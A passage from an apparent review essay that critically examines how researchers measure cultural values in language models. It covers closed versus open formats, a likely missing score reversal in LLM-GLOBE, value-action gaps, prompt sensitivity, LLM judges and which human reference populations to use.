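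Some prompts did separate the American and Chinese models. One was about whether a professor should give a bonus point to each student who submits a course evaluation or to the whole class if enough students do. All four American models rewarded individuals. Three of the four Chinese models chose the group reward, but one of them, Qwen, added that if too few students responded, those who had should still get the point, a compromise that a seven-point scale could not have recorded.

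### How the jury scored the open answers

Four LLM judges rated every open answer from 1 to 7, and a regression combined their ratings:

score = 0.619 × GPT-4 + 0.433 × Claude 3 Opus − 0.016 × Ernie 4.0 + 0.014 × Qwen-72B − 0.372 × L + b

L is 1 for an answer in Chinese and 0 for one in English, and b is a constant. The researchers chose the weights that best reproduced human ratings of 144 answers, then tested the formula on 72 others. Its average error was 0.64 points, and it explained 88% of the variation in the human ratings, which is good for a task like this.

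The panel has two American and two Chinese judges, but the Chinese judges have almost no effect on the final scores. If both had raised their rating of an answer by three points, its final score would have fallen by 0.006. This doesn't prove that they judged badly, because when several judges give similar ratings, a regression can put nearly all the weight on some of them and lose little accuracy. The open scores are therefore, in effect, the ratings of two American models, adjusted to match those of a small group of people.

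The language term matters more. It subtracts 0.37 points from every Chinese answer, presumably because the judges rated Chinese answers higher than people did. The American models lead on gender egalitarianism by 0.60 points, so more than half of that lead comes from this correction. On assertiveness, the correction accounts for the whole difference between the two groups. The correction may well be right on average, but the human ratings covered only three prompts per dimension, too few to show whether Chinese answers about gender and about bonuses need the same adjustment.

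### Did the closed scores run backwards?

The closed scores have a more basic problem. The example item in *LLM-GLOBE* concerns an organisation in which "orderliness and consistency are stressed, even at the expense of experimentation and innovation". An answer of 1 means "strongly agree" and 7 means "strongly disagree". The item measures uncertainty avoidance, so a model that answers 1 is describing a very cautious organisation and should get a high score. To get one, the researcher has to reverse the answer:

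reversed score = 8 − answer

*LLM-GLOBE* does not describe such a reversal. It says a numerical answer needs "no further steps" before scoring, and it treats 7 as high on every dimension.

The wording of the other items suggests how much this could matter. GLOBE publishes its items about whole societies, including the same statement about orderliness with "society" in place of "organization". On every item in that list for uncertainty avoidance, assertiveness, performance orientation and humane orientation, a lower number means more of the trait. On one humane orientation item, for instance, 1 means that people are "very concerned about others" and 7 means that they are not at all concerned.

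If the items about organisations run the same way, that would explain some strange results. As published, the American models score 2.35 for performance and 2.97 for humane orientation, which would indicate little emphasis on either achievement or kindness. Reversing the scores gives 5.65 and 5.03, each within about half a point of the American respondents' score. Across the four dimensions, reversing cuts the average distance between the American models' closed and open scores from 1.88 points to 0.72, and the distance shrinks for each of the four models.

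The Chinese models fit this explanation less well, since reversing their scores raises the average distance from 0.54 to 1.04. Much of that increase comes from GLM-4, which averaged above 5 on all nine dimensions. It either disagreed with nearly everything or took 7 to mean agreement, as 7 does on many questionnaires. *LLM-GLOBE* attributes such patterns to models favouring one part of the scale. Reversal brings Qwen-14B's formats closer together, as it does for the American models. A missing reversal is the most likely source of the American models' gap on these four dimensions, but this remains an inference until someone rescores the raw answers.

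It can't explain the gap on gender, because most of GLOBE's gender items already run towards equality or towards favouring women, and only one of the ten clearly runs the other way. But several of these items put equal treatment in the middle of the scale. One asks whether leadership opportunities should be more available for men (1) or for women (7), so someone who wants them equally available should answer 4. A respondent who wants equal treatment throughout and no change in the number of women in authority would answer the five items about how society should be with 7, 4, 4, 7 and 4. The average is 5.2, almost exactly the same as the American respondents' score. A judge reading the same person's essay would probably give it a 6 or 7, because the top score on the judges' scale is for answers that strongly favour the high end.

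So the American models, at 6.83, may not be much more egalitarian than the Americans, at 5.06. The closed score of 3.77 is still low, possibly because of what the question asks. The orderliness item tells the model that it works for a certain kind of company, then asks what "this organization" is like. If the gender items take the same form, a model could describe an imaginary mining company as dominated by men and then, in the open half, advise its manager to promote a woman. The two answers would be far apart on the scale without contradicting each other.

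### Four levels of constraint

Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025), in *Break the Checkbox*, removed the constraints one at a time. They put the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map to GPT-4o, GPT-4, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek-R1 in four formats:

- closed-ended, with the survey's own options
- closed-ended, with the options in reverse order
- open-ended, with the instruction to "take a clear stance on the issue"
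- open-ended, with the invitation to "feel free to express yourself"

They call the last format fully unconstrained, though it still asks for a view on a survey topic.

Every prompt also used cultural prompting, telling the model to answer as a married, well-educated, middle-class man under 50 from Germany, Bangladesh or the United States. The results therefore show how closely steered answers match a country, but not what the models say by default.

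GPT-4o matched each free answer to the nearest survey option, and agreed with the researchers' own reading in 95.7% of 200 cases. Two scores then compare the model's answers with the country's. The hard score is the percentage of questions on which they are identical. The soft score gives partial credit on questions with ordered options:

credit = 1 − |model's answer − survey answer| / (number of options − 1)

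If the survey answer is 3 on a ten-point scale and the model answers 5, its hard score is 0 and its soft score is 1 − 2/9 = 0.78.

Kabir and colleagues conclude that alignment is stronger when the format is less constrained. Their English results, averaged over the five models, support a weaker conclusion. Each cell shows the hard score, then the soft score.

| Format | Germany | Bangladesh | United States | All three |
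|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-ended | 44 / 69.2 | 52 / 72.8 | 34 / 58.6 | 43.3 / 66.8 |
| Closed-ended, reversed | 34 / 70.9 | 44 / 72.9 | 28 / 55.1 | 35.3 / 66.3 |
| Open-ended, clear stance | 28 / 60.4 | 46 / 77.6 | 38 / 68.8 | 37.3 / 68.9 |
| Open-ended, free | 32 / 72.4 | 48 / 71.6 | 40 / 66.8 | 40.0 / 70.3 |

The freest format scores 3.5 points higher than the ordinary questionnaire on the soft score, but about that much lower on the hard score. The two scores can differ because a paragraph rarely matches an exact number, such as 7 on a ten-point scale, but often comes close. There are also only ten questions, so each answer accounts for ten percentage points of the hard score.

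The improvement on the soft score is clear only for the United States, where all five models did best in one of the open formats. For Bangladesh, three of the five did best with options. On Hofstede's 24 questions, when the models answered as Americans, the average rank correlation between their six dimension scores and the human ones rose from 0.35 with options to 0.75 in the freest format. For Bangladesh it stayed at 0.38, and for Germany it was slightly negative in both formats. Six dimensions are very few for a rank correlation, but the United States stands out on both questionnaires.

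Reversing the order of the options changed a model's soft score for a country by 8.2 points on average, nearly as much as the 10.3-point change from moving to the freest format, which removed the options. For example, GPT-4o's score for Bangladesh fell from 85 to 62 with the options reversed and was about as low in the freest format.

Kabir and colleagues also ran the prompts in German and Bengali, but the preprint's Bengali results contain what looks like a copying error. For all five models, the last three Bengali scores for Bangladesh match the first three English ones to two decimal places, so the columns seem to have shifted by one. The error affects the summary percentages for native-language prompts, including the claim that the ordinary questionnaire gave the best soft score in only 13.3% of cases. The abstract of the version published in November 2025 keeps the general conclusion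 but omits those figures.

Their Bengali results for Hofstede's questions don't have this fault, and free text did badly in them, with nine of the ten correlations in the open formats negative. The researchers found that the models often gave little detail or reasoning in Bengali, which leaves the judge with little to map. Free text can be a better measure than a questionnaire only if the model writes enough.

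### Stated values and chosen actions

Another way to test a survey score is to see whether it predicts what the model would choose to do. Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, took this idea from social psychology, where researchers have long known that people who say they care about the environment don't always act accordingly. They placed each of 56 values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as loyalty, wealth and choosing one's own goals, in 132 settings, each pairing one of 12 countries with one of 11 topics. One such combination is social power at work in India.

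Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B, did two tasks for each of the 7,392 combinations. They rated their agreement with the value, and they chose between an action that expressed it and one that went against it. Both tasks offer fixed options and name a country, so this compares two closed-ended formats and again does not test defaults.

Shen and colleagues report substantial misalignment, with scores of 0.56 for the best model (GPT-4o mini) and 0.18 for the worst (GPT-3.5 Turbo). The score is an F1 score that counts only rejected values as hits:

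F1 = 2 × rejected in both tasks / (2 × rejected in both tasks + mismatches)

The models accepted most of the values, and this formula ignores every case in which a model accepted a value and acted on it. Suppose a model accepts 75 of 100 values in both tasks, rejects 10 in both and is inconsistent about 15. Its answers match 85% of the time, but its F1 score is 20/35, or 0.57.

Stated values and chosen actions mismatched between 14% and 19% of the time for every model. If a model rejected a quarter of the values at random in each task, about 37% would mismatch, so for most of these models a stated value was a fair guide to the chosen action. Shen and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance and say that most of their scores are better than random, but their headline conclusion is harsher than the mismatch rates suggest.

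The direction of the mismatches differed between models. In 1,385 of GPT-3.5 Turbo's 1,421 mismatches, the model rejected the value and then chose the action that expressed it. Claude Sonnet 4 did the opposite in 903 of its 1,106 mismatches, accepting the value and choosing the action against it. So no single correction would predict the actions of both models from their stated values.

Some mismatches also seem to reflect a bad fit between value and action more than inconsistency. One model rejected social power at work in India but chose to make decisions for the team, delegate tasks and hold people to deadlines, which most people would call managing. Another accepted loyalty in American religious life but chose to criticise fellow believers openly when it disagreed with them, instead of the alternative, which called for greater support. A model wrote these actions, and annotators judged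 88% of a sample correct.

For GPT-4o mini, "choosing own goals" had the largest gap of all 56 values in the Philippines but only a small one in the United States. This value is central to individualism, so a survey score for individualism may predict the model's choices better in American settings than in Filipino ones. However, this is only one value in one model, and the result could easily change with different actions.

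### What kind of disagreement is it?

Two formats can give results that differ in direction, in size or in the order of a model's values. A difference in direction is the most serious because it changes the answer to a question such as whether American models are more egalitarian than Americans. Röttger and colleagues found such reversals on about a third of political statements, and Shen and colleagues found them in about a sixth of cases.

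Disagreement about size is more common and less serious. Someone who only wants to know whether a model leans towards self-expression can tolerate an error of a point or two. But when researchers measure distances between countries, as on the Inglehart–Welzel map, a small error can change which country is nearest.

The order of values matters most for advice, where a model has to put one value before another. The figures in *LLM-GLOBE* don't support its suggestion that closed scores may at least show which values a model ranks highest. When the nine dimensions are ranked from highest to lowest in each format, the correlation between the two rankings is −0.10 for the American models and −0.70 for the Chinese ones, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A missing reversal would especially distort this comparison, because it would flip the scores for only some dimensions.

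Rankings of models can disagree too, as DOVE's essay scores did with the other benchmarks.

### Why the formats disagree

Scoring error is the first explanation to rule out. It probably accounts for much of the gap in *LLM-GLOBE* on performance and humane orientation, and the misaligned columns in *Break the Checkbox* show how easily such errors get into a table. It doesn't explain the political results, where human readers confirmed the labels and the changes all went in the same direction.

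The answer options are a better explanation there. In an earlier study that Röttger and colleagues review, GPT-3.5 looked much more centrist on a version of the Political Compass Test with negated statements. A model with a fixed opinion should agree with a statement and disagree with its negation, but one that tends to agree with both will end up near the centre. The effect of reversing the options in Kabir and colleagues' experiment also supports this explanation. But the options can't explain everything, because the two open formats in that experiment had none, and the average soft score for Germany still rose from 60 to 72 when the prompt no longer required a clear stance.

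Part of that change could come from training chatbots not to take sides on contested subjects. A model that would normally set out both positions must pick one when the prompt requires a verdict, and the number it gives may have little to do with what it would write to a user. This should matter most for politics and religion, and less for gender and family, on which Claude Sonnet 4 usually gave Pourdavood a clear recommendation.

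In Kabir and colleagues' study, 5–7% of the free answers that models gave as Germans or Americans had no codable position, mostly on questions about God and abortion. One of the examples calls abortion "a decision that should be left up to the individual woman", which many readers would take as a clear, individualist position. Another says that faith is a private matter, which people in a devout society might well dispute. Treating such answers as missing discards some of the best evidence of a cultural default. All the answers given as a Bangladeshi could be coded, so whether the models gave a codable position depended on the persona as well as the topic.

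Finally, both formats may be accurate but measure different things. A model could rate duty to parents highly on a survey and still tell a newly married woman to keep her job, because her question also involves her income, her marriage and what she says she wants. People do this too, and it doesn't make their survey answers false. If this is the main reason for the disagreement, better scoring won't remove it, and neither score can replace the other. Röttger and colleagues conclude that researchers should test models on the tasks people use them for and limit their claims to the setting they tested.

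## How far can these measurements be trusted?

Limiting a claim to one setting helps only if trivial details of the test don't decide the result. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested this on five models, all now outdated: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. It examined whether a model's cultural leanings survive small changes to the test (stability), whether agreement with a culture on a few issues predicts agreement on others (extrapolation), and whether a prompt can make a model answer like people from a named country (steering).

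### Changing the format but not the question

For the first stability test, Khan and colleagues used 180 survey questions with human answers from 15 countries. They reversed the order of the options, for example listing "very important" last instead of first, or asked for an option's wording instead of its number. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than countries typically differ in the human data (a standard deviation of 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1).

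The second test was a hiring task, in which the models never answered a question about their own values. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters for technology jobs in opposing tones, such as individualist and collectivist. There were 100 pairs for each of Hofstede's six dimensions. The five models then said which letter they preferred, and the researchers varied the test in four ways:

- The model compared the two letters directly or rated each one separately.
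- It gave its reasons before the rating or gave no reasons.
- The rating scale had four, five or six points.
- The prompt described the model as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach.

Of the 24 possible effects (four changes on six dimensions), 13 were significant at the 0.01 level. The largest (0.770) was the effect of asking for reasons first on preferences between long-term and short-term letters. None of the changes had much effect on power distance. The role clearly affected individualism–collectivism (0.293), but asking for reasons had no significant effect on it.

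The letters are an imperfect measure of cultural values because a letter with a "short-term" tone may also be a worse application, so a model's rejection of it could reflect its quality. But a difference in quality doesn't explain why the preference changes when the model has to give reasons.

The extrapolation result is a reason not to judge any culture by one or two dimensions, whether the answers come from people or models. Khan and colleagues had models answer Hofstede's questionnaire as people from 65 countries, grouped similar countries using all six dimensions, then regrouped them using fewer. With very few dimensions, the groups matched the full grouping hardly better than chance. The same was true of real survey data, so the result is weaker evidence against the models than it sounds.

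In the steering test, the models answered the 180 questions as if they were people from each of the 15 countries. On average, their answers were 6.14 times as far from the human answers as different countries' answers were from each other. With a prompt that software had optimised on half of the questions, the ratio was 1.94. Khan and colleagues conclude that people from another country are better stand-ins for a country's population than a model is.

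That comparison is harsh if, as seems likely, the human answers are national averages. If a country averages 2.5 on a four-point question, the closest answers a model can choose are 2 and 3, each 0.17 away on the 0–1 scale, which is more than the 0.114 between countries. Most citizens would fail the same test. The 6.14 also looks too high, perhaps because some of the scales ran in opposite directions. It implies a typical error of at least 0.7, which is worse than random answers would give. Steering worked better in Daryani and colleagues' tests, where newer models estimated a whole population's answers.

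### Matching the averages but not the people

How a model produces its answers also matters. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) put 143 World Values Survey questions to four small models. The models gave either only a number or their reasoning followed by a number. They also either picked the most likely word at each step (greedy decoding) or sampled at random, as chatbots normally do.

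Libovický measured the distance between a model's answers and a country's as the average squared difference, with every answer scaled from 0 to 1. On this measure, the United States and the United Kingdom are 0.009 apart, while Germany and Iran are 0.069 apart. Mistral 7B with reasoning and sampling was 0.022 from the United States, about as far as one Western country is from another. With reasoning and greedy decoding, it was 0.188 from the United States, more than twice the distance between Germany and Iran. Tao and colleagues used greedy decoding, according to Libovický's review.

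Even a close match on averages can mislead, because a model may not reproduce the links between people's answers. For example, someone who wants religion to play a larger role in society is also more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. To test this, Libovický ran the whole questionnaire many times, treated each run as one respondent, and calculated the correlation between every pair of questions. The self-correlation distance is the overall difference between the model's table of correlations and a country's.

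Human populations were between 0.64 and 0.95 apart on this measure. Mistral was 1.62 from the Americans, even in the setting that best matched their average answers. Its answers were also more tightly linked than people's, as if each simulated respondent followed a rigid ideology. Llama 3 8B matched the averages less well, but its pattern of links was closer to the human one, at a distance of 1.29. Some of the distance may be noise, since Libovický recommends dozens of runs per model, while the survey interviewed at least 1,200 people in each country. Still, a model that matches Americans' average answers about God and abortion may be wrong about which Americans hold both views.

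*Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements* reports that changing the order of questions can shift models' personality scores considerably. Larger models don't necessarily solve the problem, since the scores of models with more than 400 billion parameters still had standard deviations above 0.3 on five-point scales. Letting the models reason first sometimes made their answers less stable.

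### When is a shift a sign of competence?

The tests above treat shifts in the values a model expresses as errors. *Repertoires, Not Scores* rejects this assumption, citing a view now common in sociology that cultural competence means choosing from a repertoire of behaviour to suit the occasion, rather than expressing the same values everywhere. A woman might tell her brother to carry the chairs at her wedding but politely hint to her boss that she'd like the week off. We wouldn't call her values unstable, and a model shouldn't lose marks for adapting in the same way.

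The difficulty is telling this kind of adaptation from random sensitivity to wording. The paper's persistence ratio compares the two:

persistence = shift across meaningful contexts / shift across incidental rewording

Suppose a researcher scores how directly a model words a request, from 0 to 100 (the numbers here are invented). The model scores 80 when writing to the brother and 30 when writing to the boss, a shift of 50. Rewording the prompt without changing the situation shifts the score by 10, so the persistence is 50/10 = 5. If a second model's score shifts by 15 in both cases, its persistence is 1, and the difference between its scores for brother and boss may be noise.

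The ratio does not measure whether the model adapts in the right direction. A model that hinted to the brother and gave the boss orders could also score 5. The paper therefore adds repertoire alignment, which compares the model's answers with people's answers to the same item in the same context.

Khan and colleagues used the same statistic for changes of role and changes of rating scale, so their hiring results allow a rough calculation. In the table, the role counts as meaningful context and the number of scale points as incidental.

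| Dimension | Shift across roles | Shift across rating scales | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty avoidance | 0.338 | 0.043 | 7.9 |
| Long-term orientation | 0.367 | 0.067 | 5.5 |
| Individualism | 0.293 | 0.069 | 4.2 |
| Masculinity | 0.088 | 0.031 | 2.8 |
| Power distance | 0.106 | 0.046 | 2.3 |
| Indulgence | 0.064 | 0.088 | 0.7 |

On this reading, much of the movement on the first three dimensions looks like adaptation. Khan and colleagues would disagree, since they chose the three roles because they thought the role shouldn't affect what makes a good letter. But a career coach and a hiring manager might reasonably want different things, so the result depends largely on which changes the researcher treats as meaningful. It also depends on which incidental change the researcher picks. Asking for reasons moved long-term orientation far more than the rating scale did, and using it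 instead of the rating scale would make the models look much less competent. Changing an answer because the options are in reverse order isn't competent under any theory of culture.

### The case for forced choices

Researchers can also check only whether models keep the same order, instead of relying on their exact scores. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) does this with 224 short scenarios based on the two axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map. In each scenario, the model must choose between two defensible actions. Its score is the share of its choices that are secular on one axis, and the share that are "emancipative", favouring autonomy and equality over obedience, on the other.

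The scenarios cover seven themes, such as family and work, and give the model one of four roles: advising someone, acting as an agent, choosing on a person's behalf, or judging what somebody else has done. Didenko and colleagues tested 20 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several Russian ones, and repeated the test with 11 of them in Russian and at a second temperature. The table shows how well the rankings agreed, measured by average rank correlation, when one feature changed.

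| What changed | Models | Obedient–emancipative | Sacred–secular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 11 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Language (English or Russian) | 11 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Role | 20 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Theme | 20 | 0.59 | 0.41 |

All of these correlations are better than chance, but the scores themselves changed a lot. The models chose the secular or emancipative option 57% of the time as agents and 80% of the time when judging other people. Didenko and colleagues conclude that the ranking of models is robust even though the scores are not. This is true for language and temperature, but it overstates how stable the ranking is across roles. When the role changed, T-lite rose from 19th to 4th on the emancipative axis, and gpt-oss-120b fell from 4th to 18th on the secular axis. Claude Sonnet 4.5, however, ranked first or second on both axes in every role.

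Even a stable ranking may reflect the order of the options rather than the models' cultural defaults. The options always appeared in the same order, and in 129 of the 141 scenarios that the researchers could classify automatically, the secular or emancipative option came second. A model that tends to pick the second option would score high in every role, language and theme. A pilot study found no substantial effect of order, but the researchers no longer have its details and plan to repeat the test with the order reversed. They also have no human answers to these scenarios, so they can't tell whether even the top model is more emancipative than people in any country.

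The argument for forced choices is that free text may yield nothing to measure. Didenko and colleagues, who adapted the scenario format of *CDEval* (2023), cite a check from its development in which five of six free-text answers by GPT-4 were balanced and expressed no preference. Six answers are very few, but Khan and colleagues found the same tendency in a larger test. They followed an experiment by Mazeika and colleagues and asked GPT-4o to choose between saving lives in different countries. It favoured some nationalities over others when it had to take a side, but chose the neutral option every time one was available.

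Khan and colleagues take this as evidence that the forced preferences come from the test. A defender of forced choice could reply that a model can have a leaning and still answer neutrally when allowed to. Which result matters depends on the use. If users ask for an opinion and receive a balanced essay, a forced preference describes something they will never see. But a model that screens job applications has to favour some candidates over others, so its forced preferences matter. As models increasingly act for people instead of only writing to them, more of their tasks will resemble a forced choice.

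Making a model choose between two actions also prevents it from agreeing with both sides, which models often do on questionnaires. Didenko and colleagues cite a study of 56 models by Meyer and colleagues in which people's answers to opposite statements correlated at about −0.7 to −0.8, while the models' answers correlated at +0.6 to +0.8. But even a good forced-choice test wouldn't show what a model writes in a story. In another study that Didenko and colleagues cite, models' questionnaire answers and their free-text responses to situations had a median rank correlation of only 0.04.

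### Can LLM judges read implicit values?

Unlike forced choices, free text has to be interpreted, and in most studies another model does this. *Can LLMs Grasp Implicit Cultural Values?* (Liu, Dey and colleagues, 2025) introduced CQ-Bench, an early test of how well models do it. GPT-4o mini wrote conversations in which four or five characters reveal attitudes from value surveys without stating them. In one task, a model had to work out the characters' attitude to a given statement, and in another, pick the values in the conversation from a list of 15.

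OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.62 and 0.64 on attitudes, compared with 0.69 for people, and both scored about 0.81 on picking values, compared with 0.77 for people. These models are now old, and the comparison with people was always uncertain. Only three people took part, reading 25 stories, and their accuracy on attitudes ranged from about 50% to 80%. The correct answer was whatever GPT-4o mini was told to put into the story, and some stories may not have conveyed it. Many of the errors were also differences of degree. Merging similar answers, such as "probably should" and "definitely should", raised DeepSeek-R1's score to 0.84.

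People also disagree about which value a text expresses. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026), pairs of annotators chose the main value in each of 1,000 Russian texts from a list of ten and agreed 62.4% of the time. A judge that disagrees with one reader isn't necessarily wrong, so a fair test compares its disagreements with people to people's disagreements with each other.

Newer tests use readers from the cultures concerned. *Toward Cultural Alignment* (Ochieng, Ali and colleagues, 2026) recruited 19 people from five African communities to score AI-generated illustrated stories about living with diabetes. Each person scored roughly 40 stories about their own community on a scale of 0 to 100. Five models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemma 4 31B, scored the same stories with the same rubric.

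The models' scores correlated strongly with people's for Luo stories from Kenya (0.82 to 0.89) and nearly as strongly for Hausa stories from Nigeria (0.67 to 0.80). For AmaXhosa stories from South Africa, no model's correlation was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. For Xichangana stories from Mozambique, the models' scores were 35 to 45 points too high. The Xichangana stories were in Portuguese and the others in English, which may explain some of the difference. Each community had about four readers, so the exact correlations are uncertain. Even so, a researcher who had validated a model as a judge only on Luo stories would have badly overrated the Xichangana stories.

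*JuICE* (2026) shows that language models used as judges miss many cultural and linguistic errors. Forty-four native speakers from the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh marked such errors in 1,050 stories, ideas and pieces of advice. For example, an outsider might find the scent of jasmine a pleasant detail in a story set in Indonesia, but an Indonesian reader would think of funerals. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an F1 score of 0.51 at finding errors that the native speakers confirmed, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.50. No model found more than 48% of the errors that people spotted.

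Subtle errors of connotation, context or omission made up 46.5% of the errors people found, but only 24% of those GPT-5.1 found when it annotated the same texts. Values are often implicit in the same way, so a model judge may record the temple and the red dress in a wedding story but miss that the bride's tone towards her father is shockingly rude.

LLM judges do better when they have a written norm to check against. In *The Culture Within* (2026), two judges decided whether responses followed a documented norm and agreed with human annotators about 86% of the time. Percentages like this can be misleading because some agreement happens by chance. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026), Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the same score as an Igbo annotator 60% of the time on one of four criteria, but their agreement after correcting for chance was only 0.10, where 1 is perfect. The annotator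 gave almost every answer the lowest score, averaging 0.05, while Gemini averaged 0.51.

Adding more model judges does not reliably fix the problem. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared five model judges with three people on questions about culture. The models agreed with people 88% as well as people agreed with one another when rating how well an answer did its task, but only 58% and 66% as well on two more subjective criteria. Models can also agree with one another because they share a bias, and Jeripity Venkata acknowledges this risk for the two judges in the advice audit.

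### Which people should a model resemble?

*Jury Duty* (2026) points out that even perfect agreement with human raters would not settle who the raters should be. *Hire Your Anthropologist!* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) examined 20 cultural benchmarks and found that they often treat a country as one culture, take a few annotators as its representatives, and assume consensus where people disagree. Better models won't fix these problems, because they lie in the human judgments used as the reference.

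Each kind of reference measures something different. National survey averages describe what a population says it believes. Human-written texts, such as the essays used in DOVE, are closer in form to what a model writes, but they show what people choose to publish. Arunasalam and colleagues gave people the same everyday tasks as the models, which is closer still, though they note that people might behave differently if they were spending their own money. *PLURAL* (2026) asked people in India, Brazil and Japan which of two replies was "more typical of values commonly held" in their country, which is different from asking which reply they would want.

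In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) measured the difference between people's own views and what they think their community expects. Their dataset, Re³Culture, covers more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Participants filled in value questionnaires and answered questions about realistic situations, once from each point of view. For example, a father might say that he would let his daughter marry whomever she likes, but that people around him expect her to ask first.

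The values people ascribed to their community were similar to their own, but not the same. When Yao and colleagues had models simulate members of each community, the models' answers were nearly always closer to the ascribed values than to the personal ones. The simulations also resembled people under 45 more than older people. So a model told to answer as a Korean may reproduce what Koreans think other Koreans value, which can be out of date or stereotyped. Such answers would score well on a benchmark like *PLURAL* but worse on one based on personal values.

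National averages also hide differences between demographic groups. On the questionnaire of personal values, the average gap between groups in the same culture was 0.306, compared with 0.354 between cultures. All four cultures are Asian and three share a Confucian heritage, so adding Sweden or Nigeria would probably increase the gap between cultures. Even so, a model could match the Korean average and still be nearly as far from older Koreans as from the average Japanese person.

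The most awkward result for survey research is that people's questionnaire answers barely predicted which of two values they would put first in a specific situation. Yao and colleagues found that the predictions were right about 53% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The true link may be stronger, because a language model sorted the values that people named into the questionnaire's ten categories, and its mistakes would pull the figure towards 50%. Priorities also changed with the subject. Conformity ranked above self-direction in questions about law and social justice, but far below it in questions about personal life choices.

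A gap between a model's survey score and its advice may therefore be no more surprising than the same gap in a person. The result also weakens the case for using survey averages to judge a model's advice, even if the model reproduces those averages accurately.

Asking users which reply they prefer doesn't isolate their values. When Yao and colleagues analysed the reasons people gave for choosing between chatbot replies in conversations about values or controversial subjects, only 11.4% mentioned agreement with their values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness. People may not say, or notice, that a reply appealed to them because it shared their outlook. But a model trained on such choices would learn mostly to be useful, and researchers would be wrong to treat the choices as endorsements of a culture's values.

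### Should advice follow the national majority?

Suppose the newly married woman who asks about giving up her job lives in Nigeria, and most Nigerians in a survey would side with her family. Yao and colleagues argue that individual preferences can't settle what is appropriate in a social situation, because other people's expectations matter too. That is a reason to take the majority seriously. She will have to live with her in-laws' reaction, and she could lose their support by following advice that would work in Stockholm. The model usually has little information about her, so the views of people around her are at least some evidence about her circumstances, and better evidence than the views of people in California.

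But the people who ask for advice aren't a random sample of the country. A woman who is happy to leave her job has little reason to ask a chatbot about it, so the people who do ask are more likely than average to disagree with the majority. National averages will be wrong about the users who need advice. A majority opinion also isn't a reason to act. If 60% of a country thinks divorce is never justifiable, it doesn't follow that a woman should stay in a marriage that harms her.

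The two sides are partly arguing about different parts of the reply. National data can help a model predict how the family will react and suggest how to raise the subject with them. The data are much weaker grounds for telling her what to choose. That choice should depend on what she wants and what she could lose. A benchmark that compares only the final recommendation with a national average would penalise a reply that explained the family's expectations accurately and then helped her keep her job.

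Jeripity Venkata notes that the advice audit measured how models behave, not what people in the countries studied want. Finding that out would require asking them. People facing a decision like those in the audit could rate replies on their own behalf, then again some months later, when they know how the advice turned out. When the prompt doesn't mention a country, there isn't even a national majority to follow, and the most useful reply may begin by asking where the user lives and what they hope will happen.
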